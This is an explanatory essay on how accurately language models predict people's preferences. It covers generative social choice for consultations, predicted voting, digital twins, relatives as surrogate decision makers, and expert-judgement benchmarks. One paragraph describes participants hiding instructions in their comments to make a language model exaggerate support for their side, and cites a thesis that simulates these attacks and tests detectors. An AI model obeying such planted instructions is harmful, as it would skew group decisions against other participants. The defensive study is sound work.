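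The model was worse at writing for a group, because it had trouble finding people who could agree. The researchers instead used a clustering program to form the groups, had the model write statements for them, and used predicted ratings to choose the best. Large consultations can also produce more text than a language model can read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that the model can work from a random sample of participants if opinions follow some pattern. The necessary sample size does not grow with the population.

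The researchers ran the whole process twice. In the first pilot, 100 Americans answered questions about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and the process produced five statements. The researchers then showed these to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the new participants, 75 felt that a statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 "mostly". But this was an easy test, because four of the five statements were about privacy and control over one's data, and 72 of the original participants had raised one of those subjects themselves. A single statement might have satisfied most people. The second pilot, on abortion, was a harder test because opinions differ more, and 84 of its 100 participants felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented.

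Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, extend the guarantee to imperfect queries. They allow four kinds of error:

- A predicted rating can be wrong by up to β points.
- A generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the best possible support.
- Its supporters may rate it up to δ points lower than requested.
- The model may search only among statements shorter than the word limit, up to a fraction μ of it.

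A group then has a guaranteed claim only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as before and the gap between the two ratings is more than 2β + δ points. If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, the group needs 28 people instead of 20, and its members must prefer the missing statement by more than three points.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm using such queries can improve on 2β + δ. On a seven-point scale from 0 to 6, this guarantee rules out no outcome once β reaches 3. The average error of 0.93 does not show that β is below 3, because β is the largest error and a few bad predictions can raise it. In simulations, though, the algorithm did much better than its worst case.

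They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a view held by more people gets more words. They tested this version, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On the Bowling Green comments, its statements averaged 3.54 out of 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.06 for four simpler methods. PROSE had the highest average on all four datasets, though not every difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with different instructions, also scored them. Nobody asked the people who had written the comments whether they felt represented, so the two pilots are better evidence of that.

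A list of statements can represent both sides of an argument about the bar, but the landlord still has to make a decision. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2026) study how to choose a single statement from an unlimited set. Under their standard for common ground, each group can veto a share of the statements proportional to its size.

### Predicted votes and real votes

Even a perfectly accurate predicted vote differs from a real one. A resident who votes on the bar can listen to her neighbours first, change her mind at the last minute, abstain, or vote against her own interests for their sake. By taking part, she also helps give the result its authority. The landlord can learn from a prediction what she would probably have said, but she has not agreed to anything.

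The two voting projects illustrate different problems. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the Moral Machine experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences, but some of the same researchers later proposed using the data to automate decisions. Visitors had not been voting on how cars should behave. In the main Brazilian test, the models were given only a few personal details about each person, so they would always predict the same vote for two people with the same details, however much those people disagreed.

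Predicted votes may also be open to new kinds of cheating. A participant could hide instructions in her comment that tell the language model to exaggerate support for her side. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates such attacks with data from a British experiment in public deliberation. The attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric the attacker used. The thesis also tests defences, such as programs that detect hidden instructions.

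The main reply to the objection is that people can check the result, an approach Fish and colleagues call "trust, but verify". Participants rate the final statements themselves, and the organisers use these ratings to look for a large group that the process ignored. If they find one, they can run the process again or choose from comments that participants have voted on. The result is then no worse than that of an ordinary consultation, even if the language model's output is worthless.

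This works well when a group has a few statements to approve and time to read them. It works less well when people can only accept or reject what the system offers, because they may never learn of a better option that it failed to write. Checking also takes effort, which predicting votes was meant to save. If Ana can correct her predicted votes on 200 small matters a year but never looks at them, her silence is weak evidence that she agrees. The people whom the model predicts badly have the most to correct, but they may not be the ones who check.

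When a self-driving car's brakes fail, there is no time to ask people to approve its decision. People could vote in advance on the rule the car follows, but they would be approving the rule rather than each decision, and they would need to know what decisions the rule would lead to in typical cases.

Asking 100 residents about the bar takes each of them a minute, so the landlord has little reason to predict their votes. A model could instead suggest proposals that more of them might accept, such as a bar that closes at nine, and the residents could vote on those. For minor decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the colour of the stairwell, predicted votes may be good enough if any resident can demand a real vote.

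## How well predictions match people's actual choices

Before a landlord relies on predicted votes, or Ana lets an assistant reject flats for her, they need to know how often the predictions are right. But an accuracy figure alone isn't very informative. A model can score 72% because it has learned a lot about Ana, or because most tenants want the same thing.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the assistant has learned from some of Ana's choices between pairs of flats. A fair test of its predictions needs four things:

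1. Choices the model has not seen. This rules out reworded versions of old questions and, for a language model, published results that may be in its training text.
2. A simple baseline, such as always predicting the cheaper flat or the most popular answer.
3. The rate at which Ana repeats her own answers when someone asks her again.
4. New kinds of case, such as houseboats if the model has learned only from flats.

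Suppose the assistant correctly predicts 72% of Ana's unseen choices, Ana makes the same choice 80% of the time when asked again, and always predicting the cheaper flat would be right 70% of the time. The assistant has then covered only (72 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 20% of the distance between that simple rule and Ana's own consistency. Researchers often divide the assistant's accuracy by Ana's consistency instead, and conclude that it has reached 0.72 / 0.80 = 90% of what is attainable, but the simple rule scores 88% on the same measure.

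The repeat rate is a useful benchmark, but a model can in principle beat it. If Ana has a settled preference and makes random slips, a repeat rate of 80% means that she gives her preferred answer about 89% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. A model that knew her preferences perfectly would predict her answers correctly 89% of the time, because it would be wrong only when she slipped. Her own answers match less often because she can slip on either occasion.

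### Choosing between life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model predicts choices between whole lives. The researchers wrote 28 short life stories, each covering someone's work, family, hobbies and death. In one, a woman called Mia tours with her siblings' folk band, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied each character's income, age at death and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health.

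In spring 2025, 2,907 Americans made 29,748 choices between pairs of these stories, answering the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population. Before publishing the human results, they gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American, in one version immediately and in the other after reasoning. The model therefore could not have learned the human results from its training text.

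| Who or what predicts a person's choice | How often it matches |
|---|---|
| Another person | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Participants weren't trying to predict one another, and their choices reflected their own tastes and mistakes, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 understands Americans better than they understand one another.

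The researchers fitted a model of how people answer to separate random answers from real disagreement. From how often people gave the same answer when asked again, they estimate that people behave as if they answer at random 30% of the time. People also agree with one another less often than with themselves, so some of the disagreement must be real. After removing the randomness, the researchers estimate that, on average, 80% of people prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other.

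These figures give the correlation that GPT-5.4 would have with people's choices if it always identified the majority preference:

√(human repeat correlation) × √(model repeat correlation) × (1 − 2 × minority share)

For the version that reasons first, this is √0.489 × √0.876 × (1 − 2 × 0.204) = 0.39. The actual correlation was 0.36, which is 92% of this value. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore estimate that this version found the majority preference in 92% of pairs, and that the version that answers at once did so in 86%. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true rates could be much lower or close to 100%.

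According to the same model, always predicting the life that the majority prefers would match a person's choice 71% of the time. Knowing each person's own preference would raise this to 85%. GPT-5.4's score of 68% was already close to the 71% maximum for a system that makes the same prediction for everyone.

The researchers also compared how much people and GPT-5.4 valued different parts of a life, dividing each attribute's effect on choices by the effect of income. When answering at once, the model valued a longer life 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide. The model's valuations of the 28 stories as a whole also closely followed people's.

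The version that reasoned first predicted people's choices more accurately, but it overestimated how much they valued longevity by 126% and avoiding hardship by 75%. Choosing this version for its accuracy would therefore give worse estimates of how much income people would give up for a longer life. The order of the stories affected the version that answered immediately five times as strongly as it affected people, and in the opposite direction.

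Personal details made little difference to accuracy. The researchers told GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as risk and the importance of a long life. With all these details, accuracy rose from 66% to 68% when the model answered at once and fell from 68% to 67% when it reasoned first. The details changed many of the model's choices without bringing them closer to the person's. The researchers say that testing whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish".

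### Simulating particular people

Other researchers have tried to predict individuals by giving a model much more information about each one. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The original version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

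In a revised version, the researchers repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and more baselines:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

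The best simulation matched people's answers 92% as often as people repeated their own answers. Giving everyone the most common answer would have reached 75%, so the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that and people's own consistency. This is good evidence that it learned something about individuals. Its answers also matched the person more often than they matched a simulation with no personal information (73% against 64%). A simulation given only demographic details matched the one with no personal information more often than it matched the person.

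Some of this success comes from finding facts rather than predicting preferences. The researchers removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but the answers to about one question in ten were still in the transcripts. The model had grounds to infer the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

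The simulations did much worse at predicting choices with real money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by an average of 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. The simulations tended to choose whatever would earn the most, and the interviews didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express, but not how those values affect behaviour when the incentives change.

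*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. The researchers used existing twins, each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. On unseen questions from the same project, the twins had scored 72% for accuracy, which was 88% of the score people got when they answered the same questions twice. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job, and compared their answers with the twins'.

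Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 83%. This measure is generous, because even random answers scored 63%. The other column in the table shows the correlation across people, which is close to zero if a model gives everyone the same answer.

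| Information the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic details. They did help the twins tell people apart, but only a little.

The two projects used different scores and questions, so their results do not contradict each other. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, which people also discussed in the interviews. Many of the studies by Peng and colleagues used new material that was less similar to the data given to the twins. A long record of a person seems to help prediction most when the new question resembles something already in the record.

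Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about high scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's personality scores and checked the results separately for people with unusually high or low scores. Many models made nearly the same predictions for everyone. This keeps the average error low because most people score near the average, but the predictions are wrong for people who don't. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

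*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that twins' accuracy on unseen answers does not show how many real participants they can replace. Results from the 19 studies suggest the number may be small. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, so it was roughly as accurate as the average from a survey of eight to ten people.

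### How well relatives do

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a relative to predict what the patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of such predictions. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the people who would decide for them, mostly family members, predicted their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when patients had chosen who would decide for them or had already discussed their wishes with that person.

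People who have known a patient for years still get about one treatment choice in three wrong, so a model could be far from perfect and still do as well. Their 68% accuracy can't be compared directly with the 72.8% for simulations based on interviews, because the simulations were tested on survey questions that often had more than two possible answers and covered different subjects. If 65% of patients would accept a given treatment, predicting "yes" for everyone would be almost as accurate as asking the relatives.

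A fair comparison would have the relatives and the model predict the same patients' choices about the same treatments, and would ask the patients again a few weeks later. Even if the model predicted more accurately, some patients might prefer their family to decide. A daughter can also tell the doctor something that no record of her mother's past answers contains, such as what her mother said last week.

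### Predicting experts' judgements

Choices that require expert judgement can be much harder to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would rate more highly. This is partly a test of whether AI systems could take over some of the researchers' work. Nobody knows which proposals would turn out best, so the test uses the researchers' judgement as its standard.

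Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers' first judgements matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but the most common cause was different expectations, such as about how well a technique would work. After the discussions, judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about matched those of their colleagues 68% of the time.

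For the final test, Baig, Joren and Benton kept only the 92 pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another expert would agree with the researcher on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 agreed on 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and did better when it reasoned for longer.

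The test is too small to rank the models precisely. Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the test's pairs are not fully independent because they reuse 50 proposals. But a model whose judgements matched the experts' should easily do better than chance.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Each proposal had been written in response to a question, and the models put too much weight on how well it answered that question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Baig and colleagues also found that examples of the researchers' past judgements helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on simple rules, such as ones based on which techniques a particular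 researcher liked.

A model can be good at research even if it predicts experts' preferences poorly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. A model that disagrees with the experts about a proposal may sometimes be right. But a system meant to predict what those experts want has still failed if it predicts something else.

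### Populations, individuals and experts

The strongest results are for predicting what most people prefer. Random slips and individual tastes largely cancel out in a large group, and text written by millions of people contains a lot of evidence about common preferences. The predictions in the Brazilian voting experiment were also most useful for estimating what the whole group wanted.

Matching a typical person's accuracy can be an easy target. In *TasteBench* (2026), models predicted which of two foods a panel of tasters would rate higher on average. The best model was right 66.1% of the time, slightly more often than the median taster (65.0%), but individual tasters agreed with one another very little. When the panel was split in half, the two halves ranked pairs the same way 82.5% of the time, so the model fell well short of what a group of tasters could achieve.

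Predicting a particular person's choices requires relevant information about that person. Two-hour interviews improved predictions of people's survey answers about politics and religion, but not of their choices in games with money. For predicting which flats Ana would like, a record of the ones she has turned down should be more useful than a long personality test. The assistant can also ask her questions relevant to its decision, although most tests of systems that choose their own questions have used simulated people.

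Experts are a small group whose judgements may depend on knowledge that few people have written down. They also disagree, so a model has to learn either a shared standard or one expert's views. The experts in *TASTE* agreed with one another enough to show that some shared standard exists, but the models mostly failed to learn it.

### What the tests show about new outcomes

These tests differ in how far they go beyond familiar cases. The life stories and the human results were new, but the stories combined things people have written about for centuries, such as money, marriage and long life. They are more like a new flat with a different mix of rent, size and commute than the half-rent flat that comes with an elderly father to look after. GPT-5.4's success is therefore good evidence about new combinations of familiar things, but weaker evidence about outcomes with features that nobody has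 considered.

The 19 studies of digital twins are the best evidence on whether knowledge of one person carries over to new situations, and they suggest that it often does not carry far. *TASTE* is also relevant because it tested models on new proposals in a young field, where most did no better than guessing.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them propose new work in four fields, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its specific approaches much less well. Published work also depends on funding and on which experiments succeed, so the comparison measures more than researchers' preferences. Even so, it suggests that a model can predict roughly what a research community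 will care about without predicting the particular ideas it will choose.

In all these studies, researchers chose the cases the models judged. A system that searches for the option with the highest predicted score chooses its own cases, and those are the ones whose scores are most likely to be much too high. A model that is right about 72% of random pairs of flats could therefore be much less accurate about the 20 flats it picks out of 40,000. To check, the assistant could show Ana some of its top choices mixed with flats it had rejected, without telling her which were which, and compare her judgements with its predictions for both groups.
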